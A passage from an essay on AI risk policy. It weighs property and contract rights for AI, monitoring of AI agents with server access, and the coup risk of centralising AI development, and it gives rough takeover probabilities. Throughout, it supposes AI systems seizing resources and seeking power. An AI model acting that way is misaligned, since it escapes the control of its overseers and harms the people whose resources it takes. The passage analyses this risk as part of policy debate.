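The proposal about property and contracts comes from AI Frontiers, which argues that competition between humans and AI over resources calls for new legal and cultural institutions as well as technical fixes. The contrast matters here because property and contract rights wouldn't help if an AI system would seize resources whether or not it could own them. But if it seizes them only because it has no legal way to get them, training and monitoring may leave the cause unaddressed.

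Mistaking the weak claim for the strong one is most dangerous with the last two policies, because they could make things worse if the strong claim is false. A government that gave one project control of all advanced AI, because it believed that rogue AI was nearly the whole problem, would make a human coup easier. In the running example, if the single project ended power-seeking by AI but raised D from 0.02 to 0.1, the total risk would rise slightly.

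Thorstad writes that the unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. This seems right for expensive or irreversible policies. But monitoring an AI agent with access to a company's servers is cheap by comparison, and the attack on Hugging Face is already a good reason to do it.

Opponents of regulation need to state their claims just as carefully. Someone who wants no precautions has to show that the risk is too small to justify even cheap ones, and finding a gap in the argument for catastrophe isn't enough. If we cut the probability of power-seeking in the running example from 0.1 to 0.01 because of such a gap, the chance of a takeover would still be 0.8%.
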